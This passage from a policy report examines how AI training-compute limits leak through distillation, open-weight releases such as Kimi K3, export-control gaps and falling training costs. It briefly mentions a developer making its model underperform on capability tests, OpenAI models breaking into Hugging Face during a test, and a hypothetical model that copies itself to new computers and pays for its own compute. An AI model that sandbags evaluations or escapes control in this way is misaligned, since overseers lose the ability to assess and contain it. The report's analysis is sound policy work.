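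Seferis and Fist identify parallel training with almost no communication between the parts as one case in which their method would fail. They thought this unlikely for large models, based on experiments with models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument. If its uncompressed updates used 32-bit numbers, each site had to send only about two gigabytes every 20 minutes, less than many business customers send. The regular timing of these transfers might still reveal such a run.

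### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Erben and colleagues, reply that thresholds are only a first filter and do not need to be precise. The AI Act has ways to correct mistakes. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

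To find models that deserve this attention, Erben and colleagues suggest looking for ones that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Distilled models would often stand out, but so would models from honest developers with good methods, so a strong result would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove that a declaration was false. A developer could also make its model do badly on the tests. Erben and colleagues would therefore combine several tests and compare the results with other evidence.

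This reply works for rules like the European one, because the Commission can still impose duties on a model it has overlooked. Developers also have little to gain from staying below the threshold, since they usually use the compute saved by better methods to train larger models. But under a quota or ban, the threshold determines which runs are allowed. A developer that matched a forbidden model with a distilled one under the limit would have broken no rule, and training would be over by the time a regulator tested the model.

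## Open-weight releases

The routes described so far all require the evader to do some training, but somebody who downloads a finished model can skip that step. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer uses the training compute only once, however many people download the model.

### What a rule on training cannot reach

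Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running a model, so a model has to generate about three tokens for every token in its training data before running it has used as much compute as training it. For Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens, which would take a user generating a million tokens a day 128,000 years. A rule based on training compute therefore cannot be used to detect that user.

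Adapting a model is cheap too. The stage of Tülu 405B's post-training described in the previous section would take one H100 about 140 hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. (In practice it takes many chips for a shorter time, because one chip cannot hold the model.)

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the government. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. An authority that wants to keep a model from the public therefore has to act before the weights are published, and its chances of doing so depend on who is publishing them.

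### Who publishes, and when

A rule cannot recall weights published before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty, and for existing models it tries only to limit large modifications. Anyone who expects a ban also has a reason to publish or download weights before it starts.

A licensed developer is the easiest publisher to control, because the authority already knows about the training run. The authority can require tests before release or refuse permission to publish. But a licence that covers only training leaves the developer free to release the model to everyone, including companies the authority has refused to license. This would break no rules, and the leakage rate would be zero. The gap already exists in voluntary schemes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's new framework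 for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models does not so far cover open ones.

A developer in a non-party state has no obligations to the authority. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two best models. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, though Z.ai must have finished the model before it knew about the order. The United States later lifted the controls, according to the NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes relations with China. While the controls were in force, foreign customers had a free alternative that the US government had no obvious way to stop.

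An unlicensed trainer could also publish its model. This would reveal that somebody had broken the rule, and investigators could estimate the training compute by counting the parameters and testing the model. They might still not find out who trained it, because publishing a model does not require dealing with customers. The trainer would also earn no sales revenue, so its motive would more likely be political than commercial. This case remains hypothetical because no country yet requires a licence for training. A thief who published a licensed developer's weights would cause much the same problem.

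### Kimi K3

The most important open release of 2026 came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that Western rules on training do not bind. It began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The company's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Llama 3.1-405B. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time.

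The file is 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot stores most of the parameters in 4-bit precision. Just holding it in memory would take about 20 H100s, costing more than $600,000 at 2025 prices. According to Dell, a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips can run it. Such hardware is affordable for a medium-sized company or a university but generally not for a private individual.

Most users will rent access instead. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies already selling access through one online marketplace on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens a user sends and $15 per million the model generates.

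K3's size gives regulators some control over who runs it. Rahman's proposed limit would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, and K3 needs more than that. Smaller models fit easily under the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters and would take up around 60 gigabytes at the same precision, less than a single H100 holds.

K3's licence lets companies use the model internally for free. A company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence for the previous generation, K2, had only the display requirement. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the revenue threshold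 for a separate agreement comically low, because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to receive a share of the resellers' revenue.

### How far open models trail

Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. For each open model, they find the earliest closed model that performed as well and count the months between the two releases.

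Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests into one score. AISI compared models' success rates on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. It also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newer results.

| Date of estimate | What the test measured | Lag of the best open models |
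|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Following furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't make clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity in 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later cybersecurity estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it uses different tests. The lag on general ability grew by a month between Epoch AI's two estimates. The lag also changes whenever either side releases a strong model, and AISI found that two closed models in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

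AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them. It also treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. When a model stalls partway through one, AISI cannot tell from the result whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

How far Kimi K3 trails the best closed models depends on the test. On a test of command-line work, Moonshot reports a score of 88.3 for K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest closed models at the time. The British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, found a much larger gap in cybersecurity. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the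 best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved full control in an average of 20 cases, and K3 in none.

The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to see what the models could do. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse much of this work, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. For somebody who wants to misuse a model, the gap is therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

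### Open models and compute thresholds

The best-known open models also used surprisingly little training compute. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for models released between February 2025 and January 2026. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. A difference of two or three points on the index is within the margin of error.

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute | Epoch AI index |
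|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148.2 |

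Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 using less than a tenth of the compute. Better algorithms account for only part of the saving. If they reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they would have saved about 40% in the five and a half months between the two releases. The rest may come from distillation, better data or errors in the estimates.

All three open models fall below the European threshold, so the law does not presume that any poses a systemic risk, but they exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed ban by a factor of four or more. A regulator that relied on today's thresholds would have missed most of the open models now in use, and one that adopted the draft treaty would be too late to stop them.

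### A quota that binds only closed developers

Suppose a group of countries caps the training compute of its own companies, which all keep their weights private, while the open developers are elsewhere. The lag between open and closed models gives a first estimate of how long the cap would keep the world's best model from improving. If the closed developers stopped completely, open developers four months behind would seem to need four months to catch up, and the next advance would then be free to download.

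This is probably too pessimistic. The lag is the time the leaders took to cover the distance, and the followers may be slower. In May 2026 the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points. Moonshot's models rose from 145.6 points in November 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that speed, making up 8 points would take about seven months if the quota stopped the closed developers' progress entirely, and about 13 months if it only slowed them to half a point a month.

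Both calculations assume that the followers would progress just as fast without leaders ahead of them. But in a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders but not past them, and that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. On this view, a cap on the leaders would also slow the followers, because they would have less to copy.

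*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two people who give copying less weight. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, does not think distillation can explain K3's performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects distillation to matter less as training methods change. The lag alone does not show whether a developer copied the leaders or did its own research with fewer chips, since either could trail by a few months. Only a developer that did its own research would overtake the leaders during a pause.

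### What free weights do to the incentive to cheat

Free models make secret training less profitable, because a developer that has trained a model outside the quota can charge customers only for what its model does better than one they can download. In the worked example from the section on quotas, a cap of 40 units led to 15 units of unlicensed training. If free models made every unit of compute worth 20 less to developers, the next unit after the cap would be worth 40 instead of 60. Unlicensed compute would still cost 30 for the first unit and a little more for each one after that, so developers would use only 5 unlicensed units. The permit price would fall from 25 to 15.

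The same free models reduce what licensed developers earn, and these developers have to pay for audits, safety tests and permits. The value of the 40 legal units above their cost of supply falls by a third, from 2,400 to 1,600. Some companies might drop out, and the rest would have more reason to oppose the rule or move to a country without one.

There is little evidence so far that open models have reduced closed developers' revenue. AISI found that open models were much cheaper at list prices. One attempt at its simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate has grown past $65 billion. It describes K3 and GLM-5.3 as the first open models that can do many of the programming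 tasks behind that growth. Both models are recent, so they may yet reduce closed developers' revenue.

A secret developer can also start from the published weights, which cuts the cost of training and so raises the gain from evading the limits. Suppose that an unlicensed model would bring in $200 million and cost $100 million to train and hide. As in the earlier example, the net gain is $100 million, and with a 20% chance of detection, deterrence requires a penalty of $500 million. If a good open model is then released, customers will pay only $60 million for the improvement, but the developer's costs fall to $40 million because it builds on the free model. The gain still falls, to $20 million, and a penalty of $100 million is enough.

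A government might value the secret model for another reason, such as having a stronger model than its rivals. If the model is still worth $200 million to that government, the net gain rises to $160 million and the penalty needed to deter cheating rises to $800 million. Free weights may therefore discourage commercial cheating while making cheating cheaper for the states and groups that most worry supporters of strict limits.

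### Why companies publish, and when they stop

Companies publish model weights mostly for commercial reasons. Webster and Xu recount that Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of its successors. Programmers abroad then discovered that the Kimi models were good and cheap. Moonshot also lacks the chips to serve everybody and had to suspend new sign-ups after K3's launch, so it benefits when other companies run the model. Some customers will not send their data to a Chinese company's servers but will run its model on their own. Uren reports a similar explanation from a product director at Z.ai, who said people abroad would not use its models unless they were open.

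Other companies give away the model to sell something else. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to the way the telecommunications company Huawei expanded abroad, and argues that Chinese firms hope to sell the services around a free model to customers who then depend on them. Chip makers also gain. *The State of AI* points out that Nvidia would sell more chips to thousands of companies running their own models than to a handful of closed developers.

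Companies tend to stop publishing weights when they have a model they can sell. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. Google publishes its small Gemma models but sells access to Gemini. Meta published Llama but offered its successor, Muse Spark, only through its own service. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but withholds the weights of the strongest ones, including Qwen3-Max, for which Epoch AI speculatively estimates 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Moonshot published the weights of K3 but charges companies that resell it.

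A quota would strengthen this tendency among the developers it covered. At a permit price of 40, it adds 480 to the cost of a 12-unit run, and a developer that gives the model away has to recover that money from something else. Open-weight releases would then come mainly from developers in non-party states, companies that sell chips or cloud services, and governments willing to subsidise them.

China's supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed either. Uren describes reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on new models, and suspects that the flow of strong free models is ending. It had not ended by October 2026, when Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cybersecurity.

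### The dispute in Washington

The launch of K3 made a long-running disagreement urgent. Within days, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and with the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had already considered listing several Chinese developers in 2025, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence.

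Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open models. It noted that closed developers stand to gain if governments look more closely at their open competitors.

Two days later a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own, keep prices down, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company would. They ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and to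 act against unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories to the letter by 2 August, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI had also signed by then, less than two weeks after the report that it was lobbying against open models. Google signed too. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that runs on open models, so the letter reflects commercial interests as much as closed developers' warnings do.

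Anthropic became the best-known company not to sign. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei responds to accusations that he wanted to shut out competitors. He says Anthropic has never called for a ban and regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are not the ones who would misuse them. He most fears an authoritarian government having the strongest model, which might never be released. He proposes tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, including China.

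Both sides reject a ban and want governments to address the copying of closed models through specific measures, but they disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The letter's supporters have a good example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the request because it contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

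A critic quoted by The Next Web thinks Hugging Face overstates what this shows, because criminals can change their methods within a week and a hospital cannot. Amodei makes a stronger version of this argument about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. The Hugging Face case supports the letter only on cybersecurity, and only for an organisation with its own experts and chips.

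### What export controls can reach

American export controls have mostly not covered open models. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, would have controlled exports of only some closed models' weights. An article in Just Security argued that controls on open models would not fully contain them and would damage American influence. A later Just Security article says that export controls can buy time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI once open weights have spread around the world.

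In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at some earlier points. One is the supply of chips before training, where Amodei would concentrate controls. Another is access to a closed model that has not yet leaked, though the June order against Anthropic showed how clumsy access controls can be when a company cannot check its customers' nationalities.

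The companies that host open models are a third possible point of control, and K3's licence has made them easier to regulate. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks a court might treat downloading published weights as an exempt transfer of information. When cloud companies could download a Chinese model and sell access to it, the government had no transaction to prohibit. Now a large cloud company needs a contract with Moonshot to sell access to K3. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies from rival countries, and sanctions would make such a contract illegal.

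Blocking these contracts would affect most American users of K3, since few can afford to run it themselves. It would not affect copies on private servers or hosting companies abroad. Moonshot could also drop the licence condition, although it would lose the revenue. GLM-5.2 came out under a licence that permits almost any use, so nobody has to sign a contract. The method also works only for models too large for customers to run.

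### Whether publishing weights is speech

A US law requiring permission to publish weights might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask the government before they publish. When courts allow such rules at all, they expect narrow criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge.

The closest precedent is encryption software, which the United States once controlled as a weapon. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring an export licence for encryption source code was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

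Weights fit this reasoning less well. Programmers can read source code, while a model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers that people use almost entirely by running them. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, and a court might regard that as scientific communication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

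These protections would rule out some of the stricter designs discussed earlier. An authority with short deadlines and narrow grounds for refusal could still require tests before publication, but it would struggle to refuse a release only because nobody could prove the model safe. Caps on training compute raise less of a problem because they limit what a company may do with its chips, and a court would probably find it easier to see that as a restriction on conduct.

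### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU allows developers to publish model weights. Its AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for the authorities, but they still have to publish a summary of their training data and follow copyright law. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, so the developer of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same safety duties as the developer of a closed one, including protecting the model against theft.

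Some of these duties make little sense once the weights are public, because the weights no longer need protecting from theft and the developer cannot see how people use their copies. A developer that takes the law seriously has to do nearly all the work before release and then depend on outsiders to report incidents.

Kimi K3 may be an early test of how the EU's rules apply to open-weight models. Moonshot's description of the model does not state its training compute. By the formula C = 6ND, K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. A developer of a leading model in 2026 could easily have used that many, so K3 may well be above the threshold, but outsiders cannot tell. Its licence probably disqualifies it from the open-source exemption anyway, because the European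 Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use by large companies or require separate agreements for some commercial uses.

Moonshot could avoid European duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. The guidelines would then treat a company that built K3 into a product for the European market as the provider, with a provider's duties. The Commission would have a company within its reach to question or fine, though that company may know little about how Moonshot trained the model. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A cloud company would have to stop selling access, but copies that Europeans had already downloaded would still work.

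## How long a leaking restriction holds

Open weights let a developer skip most of the training. Training a model from scratch also gets easier every year, because better methods reduce the compute it needs and better chips reduce the price of that compute. A limit that works at first will therefore weaken even if governments keep enforcing it equally well.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its effect

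Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If better methods later cut that to 10^25, a ban on runs above 10^26 no longer prevents it. Cheaper chips do not change the number of operations, but they let more people afford them. Both changes let more developers reach a given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the "access effect" in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The same savings also let the richest developers train better models (the "performance effect"), so they can stay ahead while others reach their earlier level.

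Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes ln 10 / ln r years.

| Yearly reduction | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Until one H100 could finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4.1 years |
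| 20 times | 9 months | 18 months | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13.5 months | 2.3 years |

The last column starts from the nearly 12,000 H100s needed today for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. It does not account for the limited memory of a single chip, so the true dates would be later. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

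Enforcement would become difficult much earlier. Satellites could find a hidden site with 12,000 H100s, but probably not one with 1,200. The second column therefore also shows roughly how long satellites would remain useful against a secret run of this kind.

Cheaper chips shorten these periods for a developer short of money. If methods improved threefold a year and chips also became 30% cheaper each year, the cost of a given capability would fall 4.3-fold a year, reaching a tenth of the original after 19 months instead of 25.

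The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, but it misses efficient models that fall below it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold but sets no formula for doing so.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models are at the time, from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. A regulator that follows the frontier has to raise its threshold as leading developers use more compute, while one that wants to stop a fixed capability has to lower it. This helps explain why Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the European threshold while Scher and colleagues expect to keep lowering theirs. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, makes a similar point about prices, writing that a model as good as Claude Mythos might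 be very cheap next year, but its successor will probably cost more than Mythos did.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimate of three times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found that the required compute halved about every eight months. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold using only open models and removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

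The estimate of 60 times a year comes from a MIRI post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several scores on an index of AI ability, the post identifies the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them and measures how fast the compute needed fell. The weighted average is nearly 60 times a year, and the median is 16 times. The post forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

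A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score may fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated real progress. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at other work.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares published estimates and finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Few companies disclose their training compute, and models soon reach top marks on most tests, so researchers often have only a handful of data points. Some fit a more elaborate statistical model instead, but this requires assumptions that may be wrong. One such study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. An economist suggested that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

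The Epoch AI post estimates a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. As one check on these figures, the small open model gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a test of academic knowledge. That implies a gain of two to five times a year.

The broader estimates are more relevant to stopping a particular capability, because an evader can use post-training and distillation as well as better algorithms. But the range of estimates is too wide to set a fixed timetable for lowering the limit. If a government lowered its limit threefold a year while the compute needed for the capability fell tenfold a year, the limit would be about 11 times too high after two years.

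### Whether a cap would slow the progress

These rates come from years in which companies could train as much as they could afford. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a finding by MIT FutureTech researchers that most efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade came from improvements that help more at larger scales. In their tests, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the quality of an older design called the LSTM with 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The other improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference combined.

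If this is right, much of what looks like a series of new ideas is a few ideas that become more useful as training runs grow. A cap on training compute would stop that growth and might slow algorithmic progress considerably. A secret developer with a small budget would also gain less than the companies whose models researchers used to estimate the rates.

The evidence for this is still thin, because the experiments went up to only 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data mattered more. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Under a cap on training, developers could still clean data or use permitted models to write it, but they would have no stronger models to learn from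 once the leaders had stopped.

Governments could restrict the research itself, as the draft treaty proposes. Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly. Because few people can currently advance the leading methods, a government would then find it hard to recruit many of them secretly. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and a state might refuse to open its classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, watching the researchers would achieve much less.

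### Falling costs and the burden of enforcement

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how falling costs affect a government's efforts to keep a capability from certain actors. Each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to acquire it, and the gap widens between the number that want it and the number the government will tolerate. The government has to police that gap, and the work may eventually exceed what it can sustain, so controls can fail even if policy doesn't change.

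Suppose, using invented figures, that ten actors value a capability at $1 billion or more, 100 at $100 million or more, and 1,000 at $10 million or more. Acquiring it costs $1 billion at first, and the cost falls tenfold each year. The government tolerates ten holders and can watch 500 others. After a year, the capability is worth its cost to 100 actors, and after about 20 months, to more actors than the government can tolerate or watch.

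If export controls doubled the cost of acquisition from the start, the restriction would fail only 3.6 months later. Doubling the number of actors the government could watch would delay failure by about the same amount. In general, multiplying the cost by k delays failure by ln k / ln r years, where r is the factor by which the cost falls each year.

| Effect of the control | Cost falls 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
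|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the cost | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| Raises the cost tenfold | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |

Smugglers in China reportedly sell AI chips for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the top row shows roughly how long export controls would delay a developer whose main expense is chips. The controls also limit how many chips a developer can get, which may matter more to one with plenty of money.

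Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions appear to be that acquisition becomes cheap enough to attract more actors than the regime tolerates, that enforcement becomes more expensive as their number grows, and that the total burden exceeds what governments can bear. His advice addresses the first two. Export controls and rules on cloud access can keep acquisition costs higher for a while, and governments can invest in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. For example, checking every cloud customer automatically would scale better than sending an inspector to each.

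Sytsma would use the time gained to build defences around the things people need to turn an AI capability into harm, which may remain scarce after the models have spread. For example, a person who wants to make a virus needs laboratory materials as well as advice, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Raising users' costs can also backfire. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users move between channels that governments can supervise and channels they cannot. Depending on how users respond to relative costs, a policy may steer them to the supervised channels, have little effect, or increase uncontrolled spread. For instance, if a government made access to a closed model slow and expensive, some customers would download an open one, and nobody would monitor what they did with it.

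### What governments could not undo

Barnett examines 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers or states defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; distributed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
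| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; a far more efficient way of building AI appears, or models gain dangerous abilities by computing longer; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can operate without people |

Most of the reversible leaks are political. A state that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening accident. But nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, and a government cannot confirm that every copy of a model has been deleted.

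The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training also leaves many copies on different chips, as well as earlier versions that the developer saved during the run. Even if the developer deleted them all, it could not prove this to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Once a dangerous model exists, limiting training no longer helps, so inspectors would have to monitor inference instead. They could look for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to monitor much smaller clusters, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Kimi K3 needs about 20 H100s to run, just above the draft treaty's registration threshold, so a slightly smaller model could run on a cluster that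 nobody had to register.

Barnett expects inference would become effectively impossible to stop if thieves stole the weights or the developer published them. A model that could copy itself to new computers and pay for its own computing would be even worse. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and thinks even these might fail.

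Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is broad, covering models that could greatly speed up AI research or be modified to cause a catastrophe. Governments might disagree about whether a particular model qualified, and its developer would have a strong incentive to say it did not. Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he concludes that governments should prepare early. The same uncertainty means that a government could impose costly restrictions too late for them to work.

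Some of the preparations Ansari recommends would cost little. For example, chip makers could sell fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centres instead. Others would take years. By the estimates Ansari cites, meters built into chips would not be widespread until between 2031 and 2034 if work had started in early 2026. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 420 by mid-2031 and 6,600 by early 2034. Training a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.5 × 10^22 in early 2034, which 16 H100s could finish in 11 days. Progress may not continue that steadily for eight years, but the meters would have to cover very small clusters to be useful against models as capable as today's best.

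### Whether a few years are worth having

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would gain a few years at most. They expected malicious developers to ignore the requirement. Governments could monitor data centres, they wrote, but would need ever more surveillance and an unprecedented level of international cooperation as training became cheaper.

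One of their examples was Falcon, then among the best open models, which was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. They put the cost below $1 million. At the rental prices they quote, it would have been about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, which is still cheap. They also noted that training an image classifier to a given standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That is an improvement of only about 1.7 times a year, much slower than any of the main estimates for language models, so their estimate of a few years may have been too long.

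They also argued that licensing would concentrate power in a handful of companies. If thousands of applications relied on one model, a security flaw in it would affect them all. Employers that used the same hiring software might all reject the same applicant. The few licensed developers would also have great influence over people's opinions and over regulators. These harms would occur even if some people evaded the rule, so a leaking licence system could entrench the large companies without keeping the technology from the people it was meant to stop.

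Toner agrees that an indefinite restriction would be oppressive and ineffective, but thinks a delay of a year or two can be valuable. She calls the time between the appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, hospitals and power companies could improve their computer security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment or develop broader vaccines. Keeping the newest models private for a while lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting a capability earlier.

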